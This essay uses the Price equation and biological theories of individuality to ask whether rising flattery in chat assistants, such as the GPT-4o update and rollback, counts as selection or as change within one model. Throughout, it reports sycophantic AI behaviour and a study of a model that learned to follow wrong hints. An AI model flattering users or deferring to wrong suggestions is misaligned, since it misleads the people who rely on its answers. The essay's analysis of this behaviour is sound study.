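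Strictly speaking, the Price equation does not allow this. In Gardner's version, a thing's fitness is its new share divided by its old share, which was zero for new A. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, also requires shares to follow descent, so old A's later share is the share held by its descendants, whatever they are like. Old A left one successor, which has a third of the users. Counting by version with descent therefore gives zero selection again, and the 10 points come from the change between parent and offspring.

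Counting by product and counting by version with descent give the same result here only because each version had one successor, which took over its users. Suppose C is an open-weight model, and A's company made the new A by further training C instead of its own model. Users of A would notice no difference, but C would have two descendants, with two thirds of users and an average rate of 35%, and the old A would have none. Selection would be −⅓ × 10 + ⅓ × 30 = 6.7 points, and transmission the remaining 3.3. Counting by product would still find zero selection.

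The result also depends on when the comparison starts. If A's company had first tested new A on 1% of A's users, someone who started counting during the test would find two versions of A in use, the old one with almost a third of all users and the new one with a three-hundredth. New A's starting share would then no longer be zero. The average would rise from 20.1% to 30% because new A's share grows a hundredfold while old A's disappears. All 9.9 points would be selection, even with descent. Someone who started a day before the test would find no selection.

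### Choosing among candidates

Suppose instead that A's company had built three candidates, which flattered in 15%, 25% and 40% of answers, and chose the last. The candidates average 26.7%, so building them accounts for 16.7 points of A's rise from 10% to 40%, and choosing among them accounts for the other 13.3. Since A has a third of the users, the choice accounts for 4.4 points of the 10-point rise in the market average.

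Part of what happens inside A's company is selection among candidates, which is consistent with there being zero selection between products. Frank explains that one can apply the equation again inside the transmission term, as biologists do when individuals live in groups that also compete with each other.

The 4.4-point figure depends on which versions count as candidates. If the company could also have kept old A, there were four options with an average of 22.5%, and the choice adds 5.8 points. If it built only the 40% version and could have kept old A, the choice adds 5 points. If it built one version and would have installed it whatever the tests found, the choice adds nothing. For the April 2025 update of GPT-4o, OpenAI and its employees described different lists of candidates.

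One could also count the small training changes that went into that update. If they made the model flattering only in combination, the flattery would not show up as selection among the changes, because each change caused little flattery on its own when the engineers chose it.

Lo and Zhao's *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) treats these processes as three mechanisms. In Darwinian evolution, individuals' inherited behaviour is fixed and the better-adapted become more common, as when users move between assistants that don't change. In Lamarckian evolution, individuals also learn and pass on what they have learned, as when new A keeps what old A had and adds to it. In agent-directed evolution, individuals generate several variants of themselves and keep the best. A's company does something similar, except that the company chooses which variant to keep.

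In Lo and Zhao's model, generating more variants always speeds up adaptation. For easy problems, the gain can grow with the logarithm of the number of variants, and for hard ones it levels off. But if the evaluation has the wrong target, more variants only bring the wrong behaviour sooner. So a company that judged candidates mainly by users' approval and built 30 instead of three would probably end up with a more flattering assistant. The model is mathematical, and its simple individuals choose between only two actions, so it supports the direction of this effect but not any particular size.

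### Counting single answers

The single answer is an even smaller unit. The share of A's answers that flatter rose from 10% to 40%, but no answer changed, because a flattering answer is flattering whichever version wrote it. Counted this way, all 10 points are selection.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, use this count to study what happens to a model during reinforcement learning. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic and rewarded only correct answers. Each prompt could include a hint from "another person", and the researchers varied how often the hint was right. Then they measured how much more often the model gave a particular wrong answer when the hint suggested it. The model ended up following almost every wrong hint if the training hints had been right at least half the time, and almost none if they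 had been right 25% of the time or less.

The calculated selection differed from the measured change by less than 0.033 in every condition, on a scale where 1 means the model always followed the hint. Researchers can therefore estimate the division quite accurately, at least for a small model and a simple task. Transmission is zero because this method counts answers, whose traits cannot change, so the close match isn't evidence of zero transmission.

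Dalla Riva would not call any of this selection. Dalla Riva treats training within a single model as development, like a giraffe growing up, and places selection among whole trained models and their lineages, which people copy, modify, keep or abandon. Dalla Riva disagrees with Soubki and colleagues about which population to describe, but not necessarily about what happens to the weights.

### When users switch

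If instead no company changes its assistant and all users move to C, the average again rises from 20% to 30%. This time the shares have changed, so selection is −⅓ × 10 − ⅓ × 20 + ⅔ × 30 = 10.

| What we count | Selection if A's company updates A | Selection if all users move to C |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 0 | 10 |
| Versions, ignoring descent | 10 | 10 |
| Versions, with descent | 0 | 10 |
| Candidates in A's laboratory | 4.4 | 10, all between products |
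| Single answers | 10 | 10 |

All five counts agree when users themselves switch. In the left-hand column, their results for the same update range from no selection to entirely selection.

Real markets mix the two. Suppose an update raises A's rate from 10% to 40%, and half of B's users then switch to A. A now has half of all users, B a sixth and C a third, and the average is 33.3%. The users who switched moved to the most flattering assistant, but if we count by product and compare only the beginning with the end, selection comes out at −1.7 points. The equation multiplies A's gain in users by A's old rate of 10%, so the switch counts as a move to a less flattering assistant than B. Transmission is +15 points, which makes the total change +13.3.

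An extra measurement between the update and the switch would give a more sensible answer: the update adds 10 points of transmission, and the switch adds ⅙ × (40 − 20) = 3.3 points of selection. A silent update is therefore a problem for this kind of measurement too, because an outsider would not know when to measure. Hourly monitoring of log probabilities could show when the update happened.

We can't tell from these figures why users moved. Even if they all chose C because it was cheaper, selection on flattery would still be 10 points. Similarly, the model in the arithmetic experiment learned to follow hints although Soubki and colleagues never rewarded it for doing so. This is hitchhiking, like the flattery that OpenAI kept along with GG.

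### How economists count firms

Economists have a similar problem when an industry becomes more productive. Its firms may have improved, or better firms may have replaced worse ones. *Ownership and Non-Neutral Technological Change* (2026) uses a method by Melitz and Polanec, which compares firms that enter or leave with those that survive.

If we count the three assistants by product, the method attributes all 10 points to change among the survivors. If we count them by version, it attributes half to the arrival of new A and half to the departure of old A. The survivors are then B and C, whose average stays at 25%. New A enters 15 points above that average with a third of the users, which adds 5 points. Old A was 15 points below it, so its exit adds another 5.

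The study covers state-owned plants in China between 1999 and 2008. About three quarters of the rise in their capital productivity came from changes among plants that stayed state-owned, and 28% came from entrants. Entrants included plants that were new to the data and plants that had newly come under state ownership, so an existing plant could count as one. GPT-4's June 2023 snapshot entered the alias "gpt-4" in much the same way, since it already had its own dated name.

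We also need a rule for firms that disappear and come back. *Superstars or Super-Villains?* (2025), a study of Indonesian firms, counts a firm that existed in 2001 and 2003 but not in 2002 as having left. By that rule, GG left the market in April 2025 and entered it again a few days later with the same weights. But if we compared only April 1 with May 1, GG would count as a survivor and HH would not appear in the data.

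### Seven cases

In the invented example, every question about the update has a known answer. The table lists what OpenAI, the other companies and outside researchers have made public about seven real cases.

| Case | What changed | Old and new in use together | Who chose | What descended from what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replika, 2023 | Filters, possibly weights | From late March, for users who had joined before February | The company; later those users | Unknown |
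| GPT-4, 2023 | The snapshot behind the alias | About a year, under dated names | OpenAI for the alias; developers who used dated names | Unknown |
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Weights, then prompt, then weights | During the A/B test, rollout and rollback | OpenAI, helped by ratings and complaints | HH came from GG, or both from an earlier model |
| GPT-4o and GPT-5, August 2025 to February 2026 | The model and its name | Six months, for paying users | OpenAI; paying users while both were in the menu | Unknown |
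| Claude Code, spring 2026 | Effort, a bug and the prompt, but not the weights | The API kept the unaffected setup | Anthropic, after complaints and tests | Each configuration was an edit of the last |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 | Weights | July version in Codex and Work, August version in Chat | OpenAI, by app | Unknown, probably much shared training |
| Llama, Qwen and other open families | Weights, in new files | Indefinitely | Thousands of developers | Partly recorded in tags, partly recoverable from weights |

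The counts agree best on the open-weight families and on the months when GPT-4o was in the menu beside its replacements. In both cases the old and new models had different names and were available at the same time, so users could choose between them. Whether we count by name or by version, we find that shares shifted, though we can't say how much of the shift the models' traits caused. Someone who counts all of ChatGPT as one product would find no selection in the GPT-4o case, because users only moved from one part of ChatGPT to another.

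The ways of counting differ most on GPT-4o in April 2025 and on Claude Code. Counting by name, we find no selection in either case. If we count versions or configurations without regard to descent, we find a lot in both, because in each case one with an unwanted trait went into service and then disappeared. If we follow descent, we find none in Claude Code, because Anthropic made each configuration by editing the one before. We find some there if we also count candidates, through Anthropic's tests of its prompt.

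Descent is harder to trace with GPT-4o. When OpenAI restored GG, one could treat it as HH's successor, because it took over HH's users, and then the rollback involved no selection. One could also treat GG as an older relative that came out of storage and displaced HH, and then the rollback did involve selection. Frank warns that the assignment of descendants to ancestors can be entirely arbitrary, and the equation works with either choice.

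Both products also ended up roughly where they had started. If A had gone from 10% to 40% and back to 10%, comparing the first and last days would show no change to divide. A count that ignores descent would give 10 points of selection for flattery and then 10 against it, but only if someone had measured in between.

With GPT-5.6 Sol, some users stayed on the old version. Suppose A's company gave new A to half its users and left the rest with old A. The average would rise to 25%. All 5 points of that rise count as selection if we ignore descent, but none do if we include it, because both versions descend from old A and together still have a third of the users. OpenAI divided its users by app, so ignoring descent means treating a company's allocation as competition between versions.

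The two ways of counting give different amounts of selection for Replika and the 2023 GPT-4 snapshots, but nobody outside the companies can calculate the difference, because neither company published how many people chose the old version.

In six of the seven cases, a company decided what most users got, at least for a time. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) predicts that humans will at first have similar control over AI systems that design their successors, because they will decide which systems receive computing resources and therefore which lineages grow. When a company sets the shares, a change in them is evidence of the company's preferences and only indirectly of users' preferences.

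### Luna's answers

According to published figures, the average answer to OpenAI's health questions grew by about 1,800 characters from GPT-5.6 Luna to the 7 October version of GPT-6 Luna, then shrank by about 400 characters in the 29 October version.

If we count models by name and ignore descent, the rise in early October is selection, because GPT-6 Luna replaced GPT-5.6 Luna, and the fall three weeks later is a change within one individual. If we count by version and still ignore descent, both are selection. If we treat each Luna as the successor of the one before, neither is selection. OpenAI has not published what any of the three was trained from. The only known reason to treat the two steps differently is that OpenAI changed the number in the name for the first and kept it for the second.

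## Whether one way of counting is correct

Many dandelions make seeds without fertilisation, and each seed grows into a plant with its mother's genes. A field of a thousand such plants could be a thousand individuals, or one individual that has grown into a thousand separate pieces. In 1977 the biologist Daniel Janzen argued that such a field is one individual, and described the dandelion as "a very large tree with no investment in trunk, major branches, or perennial roots".

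In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009), Godfrey-Smith lays out the reasoning behind this view. An oak is one tree because a trunk joins its branches. What look like hundreds of aspen trees may all have grown from one root system, and it should not matter that the connection is underground. Violets send out runners that take root as new plants. The runners break easily, but the plants grow the same way whether or not the runners break. Ariew and Lewontin (2004) concluded that if a tree is an individual, so are all of a violet's offshoots taken together. Janzen went further and treated the dandelion's seeds as parts that move around.

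The same reasoning applies to copied weights. The many copies of GPT-4o that ran at once would be one individual spread across OpenAI's data centres, and downloading Llama would enlarge an existing individual rather than create a new one.

Godfrey-Smith objects that genes are a poor test of where an individual ends. Cells make copying errors when they divide, so he estimates that two human cells whose lineages split 40 divisions ago differ at about 144 places in their DNA. The objection is weak for software, because two copies of a file can match exactly.

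His other objection is more serious. Suppose two strains of bacteria share a dish, and one multiplies because it tolerates a toxin that harms the other. This is a clear case of natural selection. But bacteria copy their genes when they divide, so by Janzen's rule the dish contains two individuals, one growing and one shrinking, and nothing has reproduced.

### What a model update resembles

Godfrey-Smith starts from reproduction instead. On his account, something reproduces when it is the main cause of a new individual of broadly the same kind. A cell does this with its own machinery. Genes and viruses rely on the machinery of cells, so Godfrey-Smith (2018), in *Individuals*, calls them "scaffolded" reproducers. He calls animals, trees and bee colonies "collective" reproducers because their parts can reproduce too.

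A language model is a scaffolded reproducer if it reproduces at all, since other software copies its weights and engineers train its successor. It also passes on no material, and the philosopher James Griesemer holds that offspring must be made partly from their parents' matter. That requirement would exclude every computer file. Godfrey-Smith replies that retroviruses such as HIV clearly evolve, even though the infected cell builds each new virus from the cell's own materials, using the old virus's genetic sequence.

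For collective reproducers, he gives three signs that something has reproduced and not merely grown:

1. Its life cycle passes through a bottleneck, a stage as small as a single cell, from which the body has to develop again.
2. Only some of its parts, such as eggs and sperm, can give rise to a new whole.
3. Its parts depend on one another and divide the work.

Each sign comes in degrees, and humans score high on all three. An oak scores lower on specialised parts, because every branch can produce its own pollen and acorns. An aspen that sends up a new shoot from its roots also passes through a wider bottleneck. Godfrey-Smith does not think the signs help with scaffolded reproducers, so for models they are only an analogy.

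The bottleneck matters because a small change at the start of development can affect the whole body. Training a model from scratch is like growing a plant from a seed, since none of the old weights carry over, while training the old weights further is more like a strawberry plant putting out a runner.

Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, built an extreme case of a bottleneck. Each of his tiny models writes out a short program that trains a new model to write out the same program. Most offspring received an exact copy. In the first line, every copying error was fatal, since almost any change broke the program. But when he added text that the program ignores, one model acquired a harmless spelling change in that text and passed it on to all 20 of its offspring. Hintze contrasts this with copying a file of weights, which alone cannot produce evolution because every copy is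 exact. But people who download Llama often change their copies.

Specialisation for reproduction helps to decide whether the individual is a set of weights or each running copy. A company builds new versions from stored weights. The copies that answer users leave no successors, and their conversations do not change the stored file, though the company may use some of those conversations in later training. The copies are like most cells in a body, which can divide but cannot produce a new animal. On this analogy, a version of GPT-4o is one individual, however many copies are running, and Janzen's view is nearly right. That view is wrong for Llama, because anyone can start a new line of versions from a downloaded file, as a single bacterium can start a new colony.

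This complicates the case in which all users move from assistants A and B to C. The Price equation attributes the whole 10-point rise in flattery to selection because C's share grew. But if running copies are like body cells, C only got bigger. It reproduced more successfully only if its popularity led to more successors.

The parts of a configuration work closely together but can have separate ancestries, as the parts of a plant can. In Pinot meunier, a grape used in champagne, the outer layer of cells carries a mutation that the inner layers lack. Growers propagate the vine by cuttings, which preserve both kinds of cell, so an outer-layer cell in France is more closely related to one in New Zealand than to the inner cells beside it. The vine is still one plant. But cuttings keep the layers together, whereas a company can combine any prompt with any weights. OpenAI apparently kept GPT-4o's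 new instructions when it restored the old weights. A configuration can therefore work as one thing without passing on its traits as a unit.

### Replacement without multiplication

Insects that go through metamorphosis can lose most of their cells and build a very different body. Godfrey-Smith distinguishes this from the kind of reproduction that matters for evolution because one caterpillar can become only one butterfly. If nothing in a population ever multiplies, some members can do better than others only if some disappear without being replaced, so the population keeps shrinking.

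If the companies behind three chat assistants keep replacing each version with one new version, there are still three assistants after ten rounds of updates, however different they have become, and none has left more successors than another. This kind of update is closer to metamorphosis than to reproduction, even if every weight has changed, and that would still be true if each new version had a new name.

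An update may look different inside the company than it does to users. Users saw the April 2025 update of GPT-4o as one assistant turning into another. But if engineers trained all the candidates for that update from the same weights, many models came from one, and most were eliminated before release. With open-weight models, this branching happens in public, since hundreds of models can be derived from one version of Llama while it remains in use.

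### Trained models as organisms

Dalla Riva treats training as development and each trained model as an organism, which reproduces when developers fine-tune it, distil it or use it to build the next generation. On this view, an assistant that is retrained but keeps its name is a new organism.

A result about prompts supports the emphasis on weights. If a model's weights produce the same response to two situations whatever the surrounding text, no prompt can make the model tell the situations apart. A prompt only selects among responses the weights already allow. So if Grok's weights stayed the same, xAI's different instructions would have brought out different behaviour in one organism.

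Distillation into an existing model fits the idea of reproduction less well, because it transfers some of one model's behaviour to another that already exists. Prions, the misfolded proteins behind mad cow disease, similarly make other proteins of the same kind take on their shape. Godfrey-Smith considers it very doubtful that prions reproduce, because they seem to reshape existing proteins instead of producing new ones.

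The account also depends on weights staying fixed for a while. The hospital triage software in Ferrario's example, retrained overnight for about a month, would count as a new organism every morning. The evolution Dalla Riva describes further requires that successful models be more likely to become parents, and that the standard of success stay roughly constant. A company changes that standard when it starts penalising flattery it used to ignore. Dalla Riva says these assumptions are more plausible for populations of very small laboratory models than for the commercial market.

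### Modified models as offspring that have learned

Lo and Zhao also treat a modified model as an offspring, but they do not think the turnover of individuals explains the improvement. In their Lamarckian case, all members of a lineage behave alike, so there is nothing to select within it. Instead, learning moves the whole lineage a fixed fraction of the way towards the best behaviour in each generation.

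This fits an assistant that its company repeatedly retrains from its latest weights. It has a series of short-lived versions, but its history includes no selection between them. Someone who counts each version as an individual and someone who counts each product as one can therefore agree about why the flattery increased.

But in this account the lineage only moves towards its target. It has no stored ancestors to return to, so a rollback cannot count as learning. The account is also hard to apply to a model trained from scratch on new data.

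### Companies that adapt

People who study organisations have argued for decades about whether industries change because companies adapt or because some companies replace others. In 1977 the sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman argued for replacement. They said that internal politics, established habits and money already spent on equipment make organisations slow to change, so a changing environment mostly alters which of them survive. Their critics pointed to firms that had reinvented themselves.

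How much inertia a product has is an empirical question, and chat assistants have very little. OpenAI put new versions into service under existing names nine times in under 13 months. If we expect selection between organisations because they change slowly, we have less reason to expect it between companies that can change their product overnight. Software sold to developers is different, because customers who need the same behaviour every day reward companies for keeping old snapshots. Hannan and Freeman similarly argued in 1984 that selection itself favours reliable organisations, and therefore ones that resist change.

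The main argument for counting the company, or the product it runs, is that the company keeps what survives an update, such as the accounts, saved conversations and money, and decides what to install next. But companies rarely have offspring. People who leave one sometimes found a similar one, as Anthropic's founders did after leaving OpenAI, but this happens too rarely for heredity to be a strong force. Godfrey-Smith distinguishes organisms, which keep themselves going, from "Darwinian individuals", which reproduce and take part in natural selection. Genes are only the second kind. A company can look much like an organism but be a poor example of a Darwinian individual.

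### Lineages as individuals

The biologist Michael Ghiselin (1974) and the philosopher David Hull (1978) argued that a species is an individual and the animals in it are its parts. On this view, a species begins at some time and place, changes, and ends. Animals belong to it because of their descent, not their resemblance to one another, so birds exactly like dodos that evolved somewhere else would not be dodos.

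By the same reasoning, the versions of GPT-4o could be parts of one individual that began with the first version, and a rival's unrelated model would not belong to it even if it gave the same answers. The European Commission counts general-purpose models in roughly this way in its guidelines. It is hard to say when a branch becomes a new individual. One test might be whether two lines can still merge, as in Gilestro's experiments, but companies do not publish such results for their own models.

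The four accounts describe two of the hardest cases as follows.

| The individual is | The July and August versions of GPT-5.6 Sol | The return from HH to GG in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| The trained model | Two closely related organisms | HH went out of use and GG came back into use |
| The modified model, as a learner's offspring | Two offspring, which may found separate lines | Outside the account, unless HH and GG belong to competing lines |
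| The company or product | One individual that does two jobs | One individual that corrected a mistake |
| The lineage | One individual with two living parts | One individual that lost a branch |

None of these descriptions is absurd, and some are true together. A person is an individual made of cells that are also individuals, and a lineage can likewise be one thing with many versions. The remaining dispute is about where selection happens.

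Godfrey-Smith notes that selection can be strong within groups and weak between them, or the reverse. The cells of a human body vary, reproduce and inherit traits, but a cell that outgrows its neighbours gains little in the long run unless it is in the germ line. He calls such cells "de-Darwinized" because they have lost some of their evolutionary potential. Versions of a closed assistant are in a similar position. Users who liked HH could not keep it in use or spread it themselves, whereas developers who like a version of Llama can do both.

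### Is the choice only verbal?

The dispute might be only about words. In the example of the three assistants, flattery rises from 20% to 30% of answers however we count. Everyone agrees on what the company did and how many people use each assistant. They disagree only about whether to call the change selection.

Lo and Zhao prove that the expected growth of their population depends only on its average behaviour, which seems to support this. A population in which everyone behaves in the average way is expected to do as well in the next generation as one that mixes extremes with the same average.

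A population whose members learn can soon do better than one that adapts by selection alone. In one of Lo and Zhao's examples, the environment changes so that a different behaviour becomes best, and one individual in 10,000 already has it. The population grows more slowly because most of its members are badly adapted. Selection alone takes about 145 generations to remove 99% of that loss in growth. If the others also learn, closing a tenth of the remaining gap in each generation, it takes about 22. Without the one well-adapted individual in 10,000, learning would take about as long as before, but selection alone would never remove the loss because there would be no better behaviour to spread.

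The same test works on the three assistants. Suppose C had closed beforehand and its users had divided evenly between A and B, so that average flattery was 15%. If the change was an update that raised A's rate from 10% to 40%, the update would still have gone ahead, and the average would have risen 15 points, to 30%. If the change instead came from users moving to the most flattering assistant, they could have moved only to B, and the average would have risen 5 points, to 20%. With C open, both processes produced the same 10-point rise.

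Keeping the old version available also separates them. If A's company had left old A in the menu and half of A's users had gone back to it, the average after the update would have been 25% instead of 30%. Keeping old A would have made no difference to users who were leaving A for C, because it was available to them all along.

Someone who thinks the dispute is verbal can reply that all this follows from the facts about updates and users, whichever way we count. That is correct, since a person who counts by version can still ask what would have happened without C. But a count is meant to summarise such facts, and some summaries leave out differences that matter. Counting versions while ignoring descent gives 10 points of selection both when A's company updates A and when users move to C. Counting by product separates these two processes, which would respond differently to the loss of a rival.

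Counting by product fails in a different case. It shows no selection between products whether A's company chose among three candidates, with flattery rates of 15%, 25% and 40%, or built only the 40% version and installed it regardless. If the company had decided to install the least flattering version it had built, then with three candidates A would have ended at 15% and the market average at 21.7%. With only one candidate, the average would still have been 30%. Only someone who counts candidates would expect the result to depend on the test the company used to choose a version.

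So the right count depends on where there are variants that can do better or worse than one another. Godfrey-Smith applies the same test, which is close to Lewontin's conditions, to genes, organisms, species and artefacts. Which things pass is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between products and between stages of one product's history. For Llama, the published versions pass. If a company builds several candidates from one parent, the candidates pass. If a company simply retrains and replaces its assistant, there may be no such variants, except in the competition with other products.

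This also limits the choice of what counts as descended from what. GG took over HH's users after the rollback, but GG existed before HH and was not caused by it, so by Godfrey-Smith's definition of reproduction GG cannot be HH's offspring. In the rollback, OpenAI selected between two stored versions. If it had deleted GG, it would have had to train HH to be less flattering or go back to an older version.

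Some of the dispute seems to be verbal. The GG that returned had the same weights as before and behaved the same way for users. One can say that it was the same individual that had left or that it was a new one, and nothing that happened afterwards depended on which is true.
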